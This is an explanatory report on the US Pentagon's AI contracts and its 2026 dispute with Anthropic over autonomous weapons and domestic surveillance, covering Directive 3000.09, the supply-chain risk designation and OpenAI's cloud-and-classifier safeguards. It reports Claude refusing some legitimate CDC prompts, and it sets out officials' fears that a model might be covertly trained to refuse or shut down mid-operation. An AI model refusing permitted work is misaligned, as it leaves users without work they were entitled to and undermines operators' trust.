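# Political scrutiny of AI companies' military contracts and its effect on autonomous systems

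## How AI developers became military suppliers, and how the dispute began

Since 2025 the US Department of Defense has bought artificial intelligence directly from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The first four were Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). xAI has since become part of Elon Musk's space company SpaceX. Members of Congress, federal courts and investigative journalists have examined these contracts. Many of their questions concern who should decide how the armed forces may use a model, and in particular whether a model may run weapons that choose their own targets.

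The question became an open conflict in February 2026. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Agencies can exclude a supplier with this designation from contracts and subcontracts. Since September 2025 the Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War, the name used in most documents from the dispute.

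### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, meaning the government could spend up to that amount but had not promised to. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents do the work. An AI agent is a system built on a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. While a chatbot answers a question about a supply shortage, an agent might search the inventory, compare delivery times, draft the order and send it to an officer for signature.

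Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon had not specified the agents' missions, though it had earlier named intelligence analysis, logistics, campaigning and data collection as areas where it wanted AI. In September 2026, the news site The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, through a freedom of information lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that the four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended applications ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence. These prototypes later became the basis of the tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.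 The developers had therefore agreed to design military tools with the Pentagon, not only to sell it subscriptions to a finished product.

Models also reached the armed forces through data platforms that the military already used. In the same July announcement, CDAO said it was placing commercial models in these platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. A general-purpose model can therefore end up in a targeting tool even if no one bought it as part of a weapon.

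Anthropic was ahead of other developers on classified work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described it as the first frontier developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that until early 2026 Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The later dispute was awkward for both sides because the Pentagon depended for classified work on the supplier it most wanted to discipline.

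### AI agents and autonomous weapons

AI agents and autonomous weapon systems have little in common in most of their uses, but public debate often conflates them. An AI agent may have nothing to do with weapons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not have to contain a language model: ship's guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles can count as autonomous weapons, and navies had them long before chatbots existed.

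Most military agents do staff work. On 9 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform that at first offered Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) listed writing documents and conducting research as typical tasks. The platform could handle sensitive information but not classified material. Within five months more than 1.3 million people had used it and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the Department of War's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (1 May 2026). These figures don't measure how well the agents worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence, as of April, that the Pentagon was running any frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

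Targeting lies between the two, and the separation is harder to keep there. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth set up one project, Enterprise Agents, for office work and another, Agent Network, for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

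The war with Iran in early 2026 is an example. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cites a source familiar with Claude's military uses, who said its main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and surface relevant items faster than an analyst could. This is similar to what a researcher does with documents, but when the reports concern enemy positions, the result is a list of possible targets, which officers review and pass on for attack. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop.

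Montgomery was outside the government when he spoke, and he was describing the whole campaign, not only Claude's part in it. CBS News did not report whether Claude carried out a series of steps as an agent or answered analysts' questions one at a time. Still, if his figure is about right, it means one potential target every minute and a half, day and night. Many officers may share the work of choosing among these targets, but they are choosing from those the software presents.

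This is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a person selects each target. It would become one if the list were connected to a weapon and a person no longer had to approve the targets. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later described this possibility in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), saying that Claude could identify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for attack had been met and launch the strike. The two arrangements might use the same model but differ in when a person has to make a decision. For this reason, some analysts think the present definition draws the line in the wrong place. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, whether or not it is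 inside a drone.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department issued the first version in 2012, and the version that applied during the dispute took effect in January 2023. Neither the directive nor any other US policy bans autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects several news reports that said otherwise.

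Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and must judge that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They do not have to approve each shot or control the weapon by hand, so a commander who has made these decisions may send out a weapon that then finds and attacks targets by itself. The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.

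The Directive sorts weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon, often described as having a human "in the loop", engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though its software may still track objects, rank them and time the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile that hunts for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. An operator-supervised weapon, with a human "on the loop", selects targets itself, but a person can stop it. The Department of Defense also classes this as autonomous. Amodei, by contrast, used "fully autonomous" for weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". The two sides in the 2026 dispute were therefore using similar words for sets of weapons that only partly overlap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions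 Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes how far the Directive's vocabulary has spread into such public arguments.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, each time from three senior officials. Before formal development these are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to verify, among other things, that:

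- the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment;
- the weapon will keep to the time and area that its operators intend, and will otherwise break off or ask for further instructions;
- the design and the plan for its use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- plans for realistic testing exist, and lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

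Before the weapon enters operational use (fielding), the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering as a reviewer. The reviewers now need results rather than plans. The weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference, and its operators must be trained and able to switch functions on and off. There must also be a way to correct bad behaviour quickly by reprogramming, and the legal review must be finished. If the military later changes the algorithms, targets or operating environment so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval, the process starts again.

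Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, though they still need ordinary testing and legal checks. The same is true of operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles, and of systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so research and early prototypes come before the first approval.

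The Directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for AI developers. It plainly covers an agent that writes personnel reports. Software that proposes targets to an officer is either excluded as well or, if it forms part of a weapon, classed as semi-autonomous, and it does not need the three signatures in either case. Any protection at that stage has to come from other military rules, the law, or the terms on which the developer supplied the model.

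The Directive is also an internal policy that the executive branch can change without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced the human role.

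### From "any lawful use" to the ultimatum

The dispute began over the terms on which developers supplied their models. A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models, and Anthropic's prohibited, for example, using them to design weapons. In the Department of War's January strategy, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language allows the Pentagon to use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's own policy. The strategy's main theme was speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and held that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect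 alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as its makers and users intend.

Talks with Anthropic had been going on for some time, and a military operation that month made them worse. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and reportedly used Claude in the operation. According to Fortune (2026), an executive at Palantir, a software contractor that works closely with the Pentagon, took an approach from Anthropic as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon about it. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon and had discussed only routine technical matters with industry partners. The content of the exchange remains contested, but its effect on officials is clearer. According to the Congressional Research Service, which drew on press reports, they now worried that Anthropic might try to restrict how they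 used Claude, and they asked it and other developers to accept "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic accepted most of this. It offered to adapt its usage policy for the Pentagon but kept two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the Pentagon's negotiations. He is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Meanwhile, xAI agreed on 23 February to let the military use Grok on classified systems, according to a later letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts (Warren, 2026).

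Hegseth then gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to grant the Pentagon full access, according to TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’*. By Amodei's account, officials threatened to remove Claude from their systems, designate the company a supply-chain risk, and force it to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei published his refusal the day before the deadline. He wrote that neither of the two uses had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, and that Anthropic would help with the transition if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

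### The designation and the removal order

The deadline passed without an agreement. On 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. In a post on X, Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, gave the military up to six months to stop using its products, and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped defence contractors from using Claude even in their civilian business. The Pentagon later narrowed it to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, also published on 27 February, said the company had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of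 the talks. Within a day OpenAI had announced its own classified agreement.

The formal paperwork followed the social media post in the first week of March. Anthropic received the Pentagon's letter on 4 March, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei read the letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 5 March an unnamed senior official told reporters that the designation was "effective immediately", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth also notified House and Senate leaders and several committees, including the Armed Services Committees, which oversee the Pentagon. In that notice, which Tiron obtained, he attributed the risk to "restrictions on the use of its products and services" and stated that no less intrusive measure was reasonably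 available. The government had taken similar steps against foreign firms such as the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei but, as far as is known, never against an American one.

In a memorandum on 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using them in Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only if the activity was mission-critical, had no workable alternative and came with a plan to reduce the risk. CBS News, which obtained the memorandum, also reported that the military was using Claude in the war with Iran at the time.

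Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March. On 2 April, Davies issued a second, almost identical memorandum that restarted the 180 days, moving the removal deadline from 2 to 29 September. Breaking Defense compared the two memoranda and found that the second omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, and contractors had to find out which of their suppliers' programs relied on Claude.

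### The May agreements

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports list only seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the morning's announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). SpaceX was on the list because it had absorbed xAI, so three of the four developers from July 2025 reappeared. The others were the chipmaker Nvidia, three large cloud providers and Reflection, a start-up that, as Warren pointed out in July, had yet to release a model to the public.

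The agreements cover the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 classified networks, and the Department of War said their purpose was "lawful operational use". The department did not publish the contracts with the announcement, but it said it wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one, as it largely had on Anthropic for classified work. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that Anthropic was not among the suppliers because of the dispute over its restrictions, and that the military still had almost five months to finish removing Claude.

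## The case for letting the military decide every lawful use

Hegseth and Michael argued for "any lawful use" terms in public and in the negotiations, and Justice Department lawyers defended the demand in court. Their main ally outside government was the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration. It filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit.

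### Who answers for the use of force

The Pentagon's defenders argue that a company should have no say over which lawful operations go ahead, because a president can lose an election and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut the budget, while nobody votes for a software company's chief executive. In his post of 27 February, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In an April post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote that "operational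 control" belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department.

AFPI lawyer Thayer (2026) argued in *In Claude We Trust?* that the federal government, including Congress, should decide the terms of war, and that a company worried about mass surveillance under current law should take its case to Congress instead of writing its own rule into a contract. He added that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, a private company that controls its military use holds a great deal of power. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, AFPI's chief legal officer, O'Neill (2026), objected to a "private permission structure" in national defence. The D.C. Circuit's majority later accepted the premise, writing that the president and the secretary must "balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label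 on Anthropic*.

Anthropic did not claim a right to choose operations. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A supplier that will not sell its product for one purpose limits what the military can do with that product, but the military can still look for another supplier. Thayer (2026) came close to granting this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a company may "decline its business" but may not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

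The two sides disagree about whether a condition written into a contract amounts to a veto. According to the district court, both exceptions were already in Anthropic's terms when the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Accountable officials had accepted the conditions. Accountability is a good reason for their successors to refuse such conditions in the next contract, but a weaker reason to complain about a company that kept to the old ones.

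### Whether the software will work on the day

The second, practical argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work when the operation starts. If Claude stops while sorting thousands of intelligence reports, the staff cannot quickly finish the work by hand.

Michael set out this worry in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. The government repeated the point about manipulation in its first court filing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle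 added that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The worry was that Anthropic, which already had two exceptions, might want a third once the military depended on it more.

Thayer thinks the wording of Anthropic's prohibitions, which he calls "extremely vague", makes this worse. Suppose Claude ranks a hundred targets, an officer approves the whole list in a minute, and drones attack them over the following hour. Lawyers could argue about whether that is lethal autonomous warfare. If the supplier's interpretation counts, commanders may not know in advance which plans they can rely on.

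Anthropic can withhold functions in the commercial version of Claude in three ways: it trains the model to decline some requests, uses monitoring software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and binds customers by contract to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring software can record risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot enforce the usage policy by technical means, because it does not see the military's prompts. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

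The company submitted evidence of all this to the district court, and the government did not dispute it. That ruled out Michael's most alarming scenario, in which a company switches off its software during a battle. The remaining worry was about later versions. Developers cannot update a model like ordinary software, so they train a replacement, which the military has to adopt if it wants to keep up. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" build its own moral and policy judgments into the next model. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, took this seriously at the hearing, remarking that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today".

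The Pentagon, not Anthropic, tests each new version before using it, but no test covers every situation, so unwanted behavior could go undetected. That is true of every developer's models, which weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in particular. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so that case rested on trust.

### Relying on existing law and policy

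Hegseth and his officials also denied that removing Anthropic's limits would leave the military without any. On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request". His statement appears in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A senior defence official told the same reporters that a human would remain in the loop for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. On this view, a contractual ban is redundant when the law already forbids a use, and a supplier should not forbid lawful uses.

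For surveillance and nuclear weapons, this argument depends on law and policy outside the contract, which may or may not be strict enough. Its weakness is clearer for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 allows them, subject to approval, so "any lawful use" includes one of the two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude. The Directive is also the Pentagon's own policy, and as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in April, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. Parnell was describing the Pentagon's intentions at the time, not a rule that would prevent it from changing them.

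Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, agrees with the Pentagon that the state, not a company, should determine lawful military use. But in *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (2026), he criticises the department for seeking broader rights over the models while cutting its testing and evaluation requirements. The department also turned down a chance to build its own expertise through joint research. If internal policy is to replace the supplier's limits, the Pentagon needs people who can tell when a model is unfit for a task.

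### The tasks that Claude declined

The Pentagon's case rested on actual incidents as well as hypotheticals. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". "Government users" includes more than the armed forces, and the best-documented incident comes from a civilian agency.

In 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government repeatedly cited this incident in its briefs, and neither side disputes that it happened. Anthropic says it worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem as soon as it heard of it. The district court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the outcome.

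The incident supports the Pentagon on one point, because it shows that restrictions a developer trains into a model can unintentionally block legitimate government work. A military unit under attack may not be able to wait for a fix, as a health agency usually can. But the CDC was not using Claude Gov, and its questions are unlikely to have concerned autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An "any lawful use" clause would not by itself have prevented the refusals, because it would not have retrained the model. The remedy is a version built for the customer and tested on its tasks, which the Pentagon already had.

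### The question about the Venezuela operation

Michael gave more weight to an Anthropic executive reportedly contacting Palantir about the capture of Maduro. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says Axios had reported that Anthropic was raising concerns about how the military had used Claude.

In his March memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that was "clearly permitted" under their contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the government and may buy from other suppliers. In a later court declaration, he traced this claim to a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as writing that the episode had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make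 its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

This is weak evidence of a threat to cut off the military. Michael was reporting a remark made to someone else, and the government's filings in the district court do not establish whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or the ethics of the raid. Rinehart notes that President Trump had boasted that a "certain expertise" darkened Caracas, which gave anyone at Anthropic good reason to wonder whether Claude had played a part. Michael did not identify any step by Anthropic to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, which the government does not dispute.

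The episode does show how little it takes to unsettle a military customer. If Michael was right that the contract clearly allowed the use, then the supplier had asked about a use within the agreed terms, and officers had to wonder what would follow. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a supplier has to be able to ask how its product is performing, but the Pentagon took the question as a warning.

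### The missile scenario

In the negotiations, officials tested Anthropic's limits with hypothetical emergencies, the best known of which is a nuclear attack. A defence official told the Washington Post that at a January meeting Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. The official described Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic's spokesperson called this account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

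Michael gave a related account in a court declaration of 24 March. He stated that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines. He was explaining his memorandum's earlier claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The dates differ, so the two accounts may concern separate meetings. The declaration is the better evidence because a named official submitted it to a court, but it supports a weaker claim. Offering to consider exceptions to a ban is different from demanding to approve operations in general, and the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such control beyond its usage policy.

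The scenario is still a fair test of a contractual ban. Missile defence leaves minutes or seconds for a decision, so militaries automate parts of it, and calling a supplier would be useless. If Anthropic had agreed to missile defence in writing, this example would no longer count against the company. The Pentagon's broader point would still hold, because negotiators cannot list every emergency in advance and someone has to decide the cases they missed.

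### Why the Pentagon did not just cancel the contract

Even if the Pentagon could not plan around a supplier with reservations, it could have stopped buying from that supplier. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Washington Post that "the solution to that problem is to cancel the contract". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made the same argument to the D.C. Circuit and added that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures first. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover, and at their meeting on 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Thayer also expected the dispute to end with a change of supplier. When Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-imagery programme, after protests by its employees, Palantir replaced it.

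The Pentagon replies that its own contract was only one of the ways it received Claude. Contractors had built the model into products they sold to the military, and cancelling the direct contract would have left those products in service. In the Venezuela episode, for example, the terms in question were in an agreement between Anthropic and a prime contractor, which the Pentagon could not end by cancelling its own contract. The designation reached such agreements too. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, the majority wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. Swingle also told the court that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

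This answers Ball, because cancellation alone would not have removed Claude from military systems. It is less convincing against a middle course, in which the Pentagon would have identified the sensitive systems and told contractors to replace Claude in those. That would have taken time, but so did the designation, since the Pentagon gave its own units and contractors 180 days and then restarted that period.

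The government's lawyers also narrowed the designation as the case went on. In California, where the dispute concerned one of the two supply-chain statutes the Pentagon had invoked, they said the designation would not cover projects in which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. The designation might therefore not apply to a contractor whose engineers use an ordinary Claude subscription to write code for a military product. Hegseth had told Congress that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the district court found nothing in his letters, Michael's memorandum or the rest of the government's file about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

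## The case for limits set by the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI both opposed the use of their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without a human decision, but they tried to prevent these uses in different ways. Anthropic wanted two prohibitions in its contract and would have relied on the Pentagon to obey them. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term but kept control over how it delivered its models, so that its safety software and staff could monitor for forbidden uses.

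### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons concerns the current state of the technology. Amodei wrote in February that partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, are vital to the defence of democracy, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he thought current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them, and that such weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops without safeguards that do not yet exist. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, adds that Claude, like every AI model, can give wrong answers and behave unpredictably. In lethal autonomous warfare, an error could contribute to the deaths of American troops or civilians.

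The Pentagon also wants reliable weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons before it fields them. It and Anthropic disagree over who decides that a model is ready. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, while the Pentagon knows the weapon, the enemy and the rules of engagement. Under Anthropic's terms, both would have had to agree, because the Pentagon could not have gone ahead until the company lifted its ban. Amodei offered joint research on reliability, which might have given both sides the same test results, but the Pentagon did not accept.

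Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would remain if models improved, and might grow stronger. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but he is concerned that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single phone location record reveals little, but a model could combine millions of them to work out where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Amodei thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

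In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the authorities need a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's phone location history from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, considers that ruling "narrow" and says it does not address data purchases, as two civil-liberties organisations, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), noted in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). If the agency is right, a contract for "any lawful use" lets it run a model over any data it buys. The two organisations also warned that government lawyers sometimes decide in secret what is lawful, as they did for the warrantless wiretapping that began soon after September 2001.

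Anthropic's own limits may be less strict than they sound. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report that the company had not objected to using Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages to people abroad.

### What a contractual ban can stop

Suppose a contractor wants to connect Claude to armed drones so that Claude picks targets from video and orders the strikes. If the agreement includes Anthropic's ban on this use, the contractor's lawyers should notice the problem while the project is still a proposal. The contractor can then choose another model, have an officer select each target, or ask Anthropic for an exception. If it builds the system anyway, it breaks the agreement, and Anthropic can end the contract or go to court.

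To enforce its ban, Anthropic has to find out about violations, which is hard when it cannot see the military's prompts. A secret violation could continue for a long time, and cancelling the contract would not by itself end it, because the company cannot shut down an installed copy of Claude. This lack of access and control was Anthropic's best defence against the charge that it might sabotage an operation, but it also made the ban depend on the Pentagon's good faith.

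Anthropic could also train later versions to refuse certain tasks, as the Pentagon feared it would. But training is a clumsy way to enforce this ban, because a model asked to rank a hundred images of vehicles may have no information about whether an officer will check the list or a drone will act on it.

A ban that the supplier cannot enforce may still change what a customer does, especially if the customer's lawyers review its contracts and operations. The Pentagon seems to have expected the wording to affect its conduct. According to Anthropic's brief, the government told the California court that it would not have taken any of the challenged actions if the company had accepted the government's term. Officials had little reason to fight so hard over words they planned to ignore. The wording mattered to Anthropic for the same reason, and in February its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that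 the Pentagon's latest compromise included "legalese" that would let officials disregard the safeguards at will.

### What OpenAI's safeguards can stop

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three red lines, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company said that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and that its own limits were easier to enforce.

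In the drone example, the contractor could not put OpenAI's model on the aircraft, because the agreement allows deployment only in the cloud, not on hardware in the field. The contractor would have to send each request to the cloud, where the model might refuse because of its safety training. If the model complied, OpenAI's classifiers, which sort requests and answers by type, might still catch the exchange, and OpenAI can update them as it learns of new evasions. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and they or the company's cleared safety researchers might notice what the project was for. As a last resort, OpenAI could terminate the contract. That would be more effective than if Anthropic did the same, provided the customer had no copy of the model that it could run without OpenAI.

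OpenAI says its cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would require edge deployment. This is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link. But a model in a distant data centre could choose targets and send the coordinates to a drone that flies and fires with simpler software. Such a weapon would be vulnerable to jamming, but it would still be autonomous because no operator would have selected the target.

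Classifiers, like the model, lack context. Mass surveillance can consist of tasks that look ordinary one at a time, such as matching two lists of addresses or summarising someone's posts. OpenAI's staff could supply the context, but only if the military showed them the whole project. Anthropic's lawyers said that any access their company's cleared engineers have to a deployed model comes from the Pentagon and is subject to its oversight.

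The remaining safeguard is existing law, which the agreement cites. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to current law even if the government later changes it. This adds little on weapons, because the clause applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons. OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. On 2 March it announced new wording that covers commercially acquired data, the gap Amodei had complained about, and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. But the new ban covers only intentional surveillance. The ACLU and CDT say agencies have bought bulk data to search for foreigners, kept the Americans' records in it, and called that collection unintentional.

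OpenAI's approach gives the developer more power during an operation than Anthropic's does. A classifier that OpenAI runs and updates could block a request during a mission, which Anthropic had no means of doing. In upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and excluded Anthropic, so its officials apparently cared more about a contract that allowed every lawful use than about which company could interrupt the service.

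### Who supported Anthropic, and why

Most of the outside briefs took Anthropic's side, but many of them objected to the punishment and did not argue for the limits.

The clearest technical support came from competitors' employees. Nearly 50 people at Google and OpenAI signed a brief in a personal capacity, as Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*. They wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". According to The Decoder's summary, they argued that models hallucinate (present false information as fact), that even their makers cannot fully explain their decisions, and that nobody can undo a lethal mistake. The signatories, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, compared using today's models for such targeting to riding a child's tricycle on an interstate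 highway. Because they build such systems and their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, their opinion deserves more weight than Anthropic's own, though it is not a test result.

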